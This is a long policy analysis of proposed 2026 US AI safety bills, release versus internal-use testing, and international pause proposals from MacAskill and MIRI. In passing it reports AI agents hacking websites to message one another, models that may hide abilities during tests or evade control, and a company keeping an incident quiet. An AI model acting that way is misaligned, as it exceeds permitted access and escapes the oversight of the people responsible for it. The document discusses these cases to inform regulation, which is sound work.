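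The July bill adds size tests based on both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the only kind that must hire an IVO, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An independent lab that sold nothing would fall outside both tiers however much it spent. It would not have to produce a safety framework or report on the risks of internal use, even though outsiders would know less about it than about any company with customers.

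Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average, a test of 50 attempts will produce no successes about 78 percent of the time (0.995⁵⁰). Users who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 50 times. A model may also hide abilities during the test, or gain new ones afterward when someone connects it to better tools. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, which makes hidden abilities harder to rule out.

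Incidents are the most persuasive evidence but usually the last to arrive, though a small one can still come in time to act before a large one. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. According to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes, OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did in September, and kept it quiet. An incident trigger therefore could not have taken effect until the company found out and told someone. The July bill improves on SB 53 here because it counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

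Expert findings are the hardest trigger for a developer to game, because experts can consider evidence that no legislator foresaw, but they are also easy to delay more than any other trigger. The July bill's 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion, and the bill sets no limit on how long that may take. Experts also need a standard for adequate safeguards, and the bill's is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable model could meet that test while imposing a considerable risk on people who get none of the profit.

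A sensible design would trigger testing at a low compute threshold and let experts decide when to trigger anything more drastic. The July bill roughly does this, apart from the gap for developers without revenue.

### The three proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by early December 2026. None is law, but each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

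Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It keeps the IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government's main power is to block a model it considers dangerous. Developers do not need advance approval. Trahan published a summary of the new version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to the Targeted News Service. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. If the revision keeps the July timetable, officials would have 180 days to write the IVO licensing rules, and no IVO could refer an emergency until it was licensed.

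The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would do the testing under this bill too. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them of every company. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, though companies would be able to read the rules.

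The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released it as a discussion draft, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

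The SAFE draft is also the first to directly address AI that improves AI. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models under voluntary agreements, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would be an unusual trigger because it could apply even if no single model were dangerous. Someone would have to decide how to measure capability before such a limit could be used.

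The sponsors describe the emergency power as narrow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy stresses clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and Beyer says the three are still seeking advice on the text.

The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, routine testing before internal use would begin in September 2028. Models would be eight times as capable by then if their capability doubled every six months. Until testing began, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify which model to halt.

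### What a release-approval rule misses

Suppose a licensing law requires developers to get approval before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a company's new model passes that threshold, its researchers have already been using an early version for two weeks to write code and propose experiments.

Nothing happens on day 0, because the company has not asked to release anything. On day 30 the model starts choosing most of the experiments for its successor. The company applies for a license on day 60, and evaluators begin work. On day 120 training of the successor begins. On day 150 the regulator refuses the license because the model gives too much help with cyberattacks.

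The rule has worked as its drafters intended, and the public is safer. But if the model doubled the speed of the company's research, the company made as much progress in those 150 days as it would have made in 300 without the model. The company keeps both that gain and the model. It may decide not to apply again, since the model could be worth more as a private research tool than as a product.

| Choice | Approval before release | Testing before internal use as well |
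|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | Caught | Caught |
| Publishing the weights | Caught | Caught |
| Letting the model do AI research | Missed | Caught |
| Training a successor | Missed | Caught only if the law also limits development |
| Keeping the model secret indefinitely | Missed | Caught |
| Deciding which staff may use it | Missed | Visible to evaluators, who may not control it |

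A release-approval rule also affects who holds power. Each refusal leaves a capability with its developer, and with any agency that has access to it, while hospitals and rival companies go without. If regulators refuse often enough, they move the world toward centralized security without having chosen it. Refusing a dangerous model can still be right, but regulators then have reason to ask what the developer may do with a model it cannot release.

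In this example, even testing before internal use would come slightly late, because the research use began two weeks before day 0. The duty would have to start with the plan for a training run expected to cross the threshold.

The emergency order in the July FRONTIER Act could apply to internal use, but only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A model that is improving its successor unnoticed may not pose such a risk until quite late. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would not block a model, but it could supply the evidence for a trigger that would.

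### Congress and the states in 2026

Congress has had many ideas but has struggled to bring any of them to a vote. Much of the argument has been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

The White House had wanted a single national policy since a December 2025 executive order, and it sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. States kept passing their own laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the draft to fail because parts of the industry and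 some members of Congress opposed it.

The July FRONTIER Act was narrower, barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The clause targeted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

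That argument has some force, because a developer cannot sensibly train fifty versions of a model. It is weaker for disclosure duties, since a company can send the same safety report to several states. A federal law would also leave a gap in enforcement if it overrode state rules at once while federal officials spent 180 days writing their own.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and that he wanted a committee to take it up in September. After the Senate returned from recess on September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

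Two days later a coalition including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). The groups asked for binding standards set by the government and for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that House committees had approved 11 bills but none had reached the House floor. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the Senate negotiations had also stalled.

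In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to speed up a bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, that would make AI developers install an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch" (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). At the end of the month, a Republican objection stopped Mark Warner, a Democrat, from passing an AI safety bill through the Senate's fast procedure, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*).

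The House also had a kill-switch bill, proposed in July by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The debate moved during the year. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three current proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift, and Jacobs describes the SAFE draft as a floor that states can build on. But any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats then take control, which should help proposals with mostly Democratic sponsors, though the president could still veto them.

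### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they decide whether to. Their argument rests on five assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments handle it sensibly. Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some governance because of its military uses. Finally, capable institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time.

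The essay recommends measures that would cost companies little. Governments would collect reports on frontier AI and learn to handle them securely. They would also protect whistleblowers, share information with close allies, build up their capacity to test models before deployment, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They would put key definitions, such as a compute threshold that officials could raise or lower, into regulations, which officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

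Winter and Bullock reject two alternatives. The first is to leave safety to the market. They accept that companies have good reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations. But competition pushes companies to hurry, and a company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, while the rest would fall on everyone else.

The other is the precautionary principle, under which governments should act firmly against a possible catastrophe even without scientific certainty. A current example is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Winter and Bullock worry that strict rules would drive development to countries with less oversight and delay real benefits. They also think precaution gives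 little guidance on what to restrict, because it assumes that nobody understands the risk.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows where these views part. Suppose there is a chance *p* that AI turns out to need urgent restriction, and that failing to restrict it in time would cost $100 billion. A ban now would prevent this, but would waste $50 billion in benefits if AI turned out to be safe. Building the capacity to act costs $2.5 billion, and a government that has it acts in time with probability *q*. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

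- waiting for the market: 100*p*
- banning now: 50(1 − *p*)
- building capacity: 2.5 + 100*p*(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 50 percent, waiting costs $10 billion, a ban $45 billion and capacity $7.5 billion, so Winter and Bullock are right. If *p* rises above 47.5 percent, a ban becomes the cheapest option. If *p* stays at 10 percent but the government has less than a 25 percent chance of acting in time, the capacity is worth less than it costs. Dollar figures also cannot measure a catastrophe that nobody survives, which is what many supporters of a ban have in mind.

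The essay seems most vulnerable on the value of *q*. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that they need to, but someone has to decide when it is clear, and the companies and officials involved will disagree. After the incidents of summer 2026, a broad coalition thought it was clear enough, but Congress did not act. A government that builds capacity without a trigger may have excellent information about a danger but no authority to stop it. Writing the trigger while building the capacity would help, although it would give up some of the neutrality that makes the essay attractive to people who disagree about AI.

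### Objections to the power to block

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is an obvious worry. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each very large developer hires its own IVO, and an IVO that reports an emergency may lose its client. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent, which would reveal the problem but not fix it. The regulator could instead choose each company's evaluator and pay it from a fee on developers. SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on the companies for their pay, though some might hope to work for them later.

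Whoever controls the executive branch could also use the power to block a model against opponents. A Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president, might restrict a critic's model while leaving a friendly company's alone. The July bill does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, so a restriction could take a capability away from everyone except the government.

But the executive already uses such power without a statute of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. The July bill's written findings, expiry dates, court review and reports to Congress would be a considerable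 restraint compared with a letter to one company. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The restraint would be incomplete, because officials might still find other grounds and judges often defer to the government on national security.

Companies might also move their work abroad, as Winter and Bullock fear. The July bill covers anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a developer that left the country but kept selling to Americans would gain little. Export controls could also make it hard for the developer to take existing model weights with it. Neither measure would reach a foreign developer that trains its own models and sells nothing in the United States. Only an agreement between countries would help in that case.

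Lastly, a weak law can prevent a stronger one, because legislators who have passed something may feel they have dealt with the problem. This became a dispute in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

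Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could forestall stronger regulation and arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If the statute's triggers are the only conditions for blocking a model, officials may lose whatever informal leverage they had. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies", consistent with what it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company later said it would revise the draft.

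A modest law can also make a stronger one easier to pass. It creates an office, trains a staff and produces records that show legislators where the gaps are. Whether it helps or hinders probably depends mostly on whether it preempts state law, because states that remain free to legislate can go further while Congress waits. An expiry date would also help, since Congress would have to reconsider the law after two or three years. The risk is that Congress would let the deadline pass without a vote, just as it did not vote on most AI bills in 2026.

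## Pauses that make room for a decision

A pause requires less foresight than a trigger, because legislators who write a trigger have to work out in advance what it should set off. In a pause, developers temporarily stop making their systems more capable, and governments use the time to decide what should happen next. Under the time test, a pause lengthens the window for a decision rather than requiring officials to decide faster.

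Two proposals describe such a pause in detail. William MacAskill proposes waiting until an intelligence explosion looks close, then pausing for a month while governments negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous development as soon as governments can agree to do so, until they agree it is safe to resume.

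### A month to write the rules

MacAskill's plan appeared in January as a research note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It starts from the possibility that AI will speed up technological change as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to settle questions they have almost no rules for, such as how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

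Writing for Forethought, MacAskill describes a plan in which the United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once AI crosses a threshold. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether AI had crossed it, guided by benchmarks that could cover what AI systems can do, how much companies are investing in them and how the wider economy is changing.

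During that month the United States would host a convention. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and did not steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would give input, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote almost all of the UN Charter.

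The delegates would draft a series of treaties. Some would deal with AI itself, including whether to restrict further development and whether many actors or just a few should control superintelligence. This would put the choice between centralized and pluralistic security on a formal agenda. Other treaties would cover new weapons of mass destruction, very advanced persuasion and surveillance, and resources that AI could make valuable, such as solar power in space and the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for nuclear fusion. The delegates would also look for ways to protect democracy and people's economic power once human labor is obsolete. They might have to decide what rights digital minds should have, and could take up problems nobody has thought of yet.

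MacAskill wants the panel to declare the threshold neither too early nor too late. If the panel waits too long, AI systems might already pose a serious risk of taking over, or one country might be so powerful that it no longer needs to bargain. Other countries can pressure a frontrunner only while threats such as withholding essential equipment or going to war still work. If the panel acts too early, politicians won't believe that an explosion is close enough to concern them, and the delegates will have weaker AI systems to help them think.

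If the panel declared the threshold while the economy was growing normally and people still chose every experiment in AI labs, governments would probably send only junior officials to the talks. If it waited until one country's AI could disable every other country's missiles, that country would have little reason to invite anyone.

An explosion that builds gradually gives politicians no particular day on which they must act. A declaration would create one, and policy researchers who knew it was coming would have a reason to draft treaties beforehand. MacAskill also suggests that machine learning researchers could form a union whose members would stop working after the threshold unless the United States kept its promise.

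The plan leaves open who would appoint the panel and what legal form the commitment would take. A president who chose the panel's members could delay the declaration by choosing skeptics. A president can also quickly revoke an executive order, while removing a trigger in a statute would take a vote of Congress. The plan also needs to define frontier development. If the pause covered only training, researchers could spend the month using their existing models to design the next ones and have the designs ready when training resumed.

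Treaties also take longer to adopt than to draft. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and other countries have their own procedures. If development resumed on day 31, it would almost certainly resume before any of the new treaties became binding. The delegates could avoid this by extending the pause until the main countries had ratified, or by applying the most urgent rules provisionally. MacAskill thinks the month could turn into a longer pause if the delegates clearly needed more time.

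### Objections to the convention

MacAskill anticipates most of the serious objections. One is that the United States may have little incentive to pause, because a frontrunner that keeps going could end up with all the power. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal weights, interrupt the chip supply or attack first. He adds that political leaders might feel uneasy about an intelligence explosion that could undermine their own position, and that by pausing they would give up only a small part of an enormous gain. These are decent reasons for a nervous leader, but one who expected to win the race and didn't fear an attack would probably ignore them.

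Even if the United States took part, the treaties might lack force, because it could soon become powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill answers that it might comply anyway, and that delegates could build in guarantees, such as a requirement that further development take place in an international collaboration. Guarantees seem much more reliable than goodwill, provided they take effect before one country pulls ahead. Scher and colleagues describe a very direct one, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's AI data centers. Each side would then have to worry that the other might use its switch in an unrelated crisis.

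The record of earlier international institutions is another reason for doubt. Many people in the 1910s must have had high hopes for a world federation that would prevent war, yet neither the League of Nations nor the UN gained much power to enforce its decisions. MacAskill replies that more specific treaties have done better, including those on chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and the ozone layer. But their success somewhat weakens the case for negotiating everything at once. MacAskill defends the combined approach, arguing that the issues will arrive at about the same time and affect one another, so separate treaties might clash.

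The convention could also make no difference. Leaders who see an explosion coming may organize something like it anyway, and leaders who don't will refuse to pause. MacAskill thinks advocates can change how many leaders see it coming. One reader of the note was less confident and asked what would happen if no explosion came. Governments might wait for the threshold while the dangers of gradual progress grew, or a panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark. The same reader suggested that some countries might offer larger concessions because they expected never to have to honor them. That could help collect signatures, but those countries would also be the most likely to back out when AI reached the threshold.

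MacAskill concedes that the plan helps mainly if AI takes off at a medium speed, over several months or a few years. Ordinary politics could handle a slower takeoff, and a faster one might be nearly over before the delegates met. Suppose the panel takes three weeks to agree and the president takes another two to order the pause. If AI capability doubles every six months, it grows by about 14 percent in those five weeks. If it doubles every month, it more than doubles, and if it doubles every week, it grows 32-fold. MacAskill therefore suggests agreeing on the terms in advance so that the pause can start as soon as AI crosses the threshold. This would remove the president's two-week delay, but the panel would still take three weeks to agree.

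MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate all of these issues now, which would avoid the problem of timing. But today's legislators know less about how an explosion would unfold, have weaker AI to advise them, and face a public that mostly isn't expecting one. MacAskill also thinks a planned convention would encourage early regulation, because drafters often do most of their work before a constitutional convention meets. But legislators could instead use the convention as an excuse to postpone difficult votes.

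### The lead a pause requires

A frontrunner that pauses can lose its position if anyone close behind keeps working. MacAskill's best guess is that the frontrunner will be more than a month ahead, but according to the note, the plan might fail if the lead is short.

The lead is currently about three months by one measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best models with published weights to the best closed models on a common index of ability. On December 3, a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier. If Chinese developers kept working at their usual pace, a one-month pause would reduce that lead to about 63 days, and a three-month convention would use up nearly all of it.

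Other measures give a longer lead. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, a month's pause would use up a fairly small part of the lead.

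None of these figures directly measures how far the United States is ahead of China. Both countries may have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores earlier in private. The figure also depends on the date, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and the gap has grown by a day every day since. The lag shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the follower may need more or less time than that to catch up. Copying published methods saves time, but if AI did much of the research behind the leader's latest progress, a follower with weaker AI could need longer.

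Theft could erase the lead, because a rival that stole the weights of the best American model would not need three months to catch up. MacAskill accepts that a pause gives rivals another month to try to steal them, but expects rivals to gain more from joining the convention.

If China does join, the 93 days hardly matter, because its developers would be paused too. The lead that matters is then the one over the closest country that stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before the next country did. Persuading China to take part could therefore allow a much longer pause than any lead American companies are likely to build.

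A company's lead over its American rivals also affects how long it can pause alone without being overtaken. Suppose one company is two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, five weeks ahead of another, and 13 weeks ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses alone for 30 days, the nearest rival overtakes it after two weeks. If all three American companies pause for 30 days, they keep their order, and the leader's advantage over the Chinese developer shrinks to about nine weeks.

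A company that would never pause alone might accept a joint pause for this reason. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives of major AI companies have voiced support for slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. Companies that privately agreed to pause might face antitrust claims for jointly withholding products, and any company that refused to join would gain the most. A government order, as in MacAskill's plan, would avoid both problems. However, a joint pause would set the country back more than a pause by one company, because no American developer would continue development.

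### Halting first and deciding later

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They also doubt that anyone could choose the right moment for a late pause, because no one can reliably predict when AI will gain dangerous abilities. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control its use as well as further training.

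Their draft agreement bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft limits the computing power, chips and research that developers would need to build one. The limits on training depend on the number of computing operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
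| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ further operations on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The general ban's size threshold is one hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal under the ban. People could keep using existing models, and a new technical body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

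Before a monitored run, a developer would have to show the technical body its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

Limits on compute would not hold for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after 16 months of progress, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would be as effective as one of about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025, slightly more than went into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Three more years would multiply that gain by another 27.

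The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a model of proteins might also train a better general-purpose model. The technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban, giving it a lot of discretion over science. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to make the halt last.

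### Checking that nobody is cheating

The draft relies mainly on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI hardware, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to declared data centers. Governments would have 120 days to find every existing cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a declared facility.

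Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, rerun a sample of the declared work, or slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips on slow connections could still run a finished model but could not train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its chips would have to stay off.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a banned training run, and when they expect governments to have found it:

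| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Less than 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Smaller clusters are harder to find but also slower, so inspectors should find them roughly in time. The margins are thin, though, and a 1,000-chip cluster found on day 13 could already have finished a banned run. The schedule also assumes that governments have started tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. They have many to find, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The schedule's two years for the smallest clusters is much longer than the 120 days in the draft's own text.

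Research would be harder to monitor than chips. Inspectors could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in organizations working close to the restricted areas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures would probably expose a large secret project but could miss a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

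Parts of this system could help MacAskill's convention, which requires countries to pause verifiably but includes no method for checking that they have. For a one-month pause, inspectors could focus on clusters of more than 1,000 chips. They would need to identify those clusters before the pause began, because even if they found them by day 10, a third of the month would have passed.

### Who could lift the halt

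An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus. It would appoint the director-general of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an urgent case, the director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either country could end an emergency tightening by withholding its approval.

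The need for consensus also weakens inspections. Any member country could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the United States or China could block an order to inspect its own site.

Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own intelligence services. If either country had credible evidence of a violation, the draft would permit it to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. The weak inspection rule thus makes the most dangerous remedy more likely. A better rule would bar a country from voting on inspections of its own sites, but the two governments might then refuse to sign.

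The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

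However, these conditions appear only as suggestions in the paper's discussion. The articles of the agreement include no test for ending the halt and give nobody the job of applying one. The Council could amend the agreement, or the technical body could raise the thresholds if neither country objected. The two governments could therefore agree to resume development without meeting any of the conditions, and either government could prolong the halt even after all the conditions were met.

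The agreement would be far more binding than MacAskill's convention, but most countries would have almost no influence over how long it lasted. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

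Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but reply that on the present course, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a reason for the halt, but not for leaving the conditions for ending it unspecified in the articles. The negotiators could add a test for ending the halt, appoint scientists from many countries to apply it, and require either government to publish its reasons if it used its veto.

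### Conditions in a public statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with politically distant figures such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

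The ban would end only if scientists considered superintelligence safe and the public wanted it. Scher and colleagues cite the statement as a call for the kind of prohibition that their draft describes, but their suggested grounds for lifting the halt do not include public support.

The statement does not specify how to measure either condition. Scientific consensus might require 60 percent of researchers to agree or 95 percent, and the result could depend on whether economists and biologists count as well as computer scientists. Public support is even harder to measure. If 70 percent of Americans approved and 70 percent of Indians objected, somebody would have to decide whether that was enough. The signatures show broad opposition to a rush, but not what the general public would accept in ten years.

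### Seeking a halt in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop several leading AI companies directly. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. According to Swenson, the nonprofits want to prevent Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) adds that the halt would last until the companies could address the potentially catastrophic risks.

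The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the development of AGI or superintelligence. The plaintiffs cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. By November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

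A court order would be binding and would not need the agreement of Congress or a foreign government. But the judge would be deciding whether these companies had broken a California law. The case could not settle whether the world should have one superintelligence project or many, and outsiders would have little chance to be heard. The judge would also have to decide when the companies had addressed the risks, which is as hard as deciding when to end the halt in MIRI's draft.

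The order would cover only the defendants, which do not include Amazon. Amazon makes the best American open-weight model, and Raschka puts that model 177 days behind the frontier. Kimi's Chinese developer is closer, at 93 days. If the halt lasted a year, both developers could overtake the companies that had stopped.

The lawsuit could contribute to a decision even if it does not end in a halt. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents about risks that no transparency law requires the companies to report. The lawsuit could also add to the pressure on the next Congress, whose incoming Democratic majority has stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson.

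### If the talks fail

Under MacAskill's plan, if the convention fails, development resumes after a month. Under MIRI's draft, development stays halted until the United States and China agree to restart it. This difference would affect the negotiations from the first day, because each side compares any offer with what it would get if it walked away.

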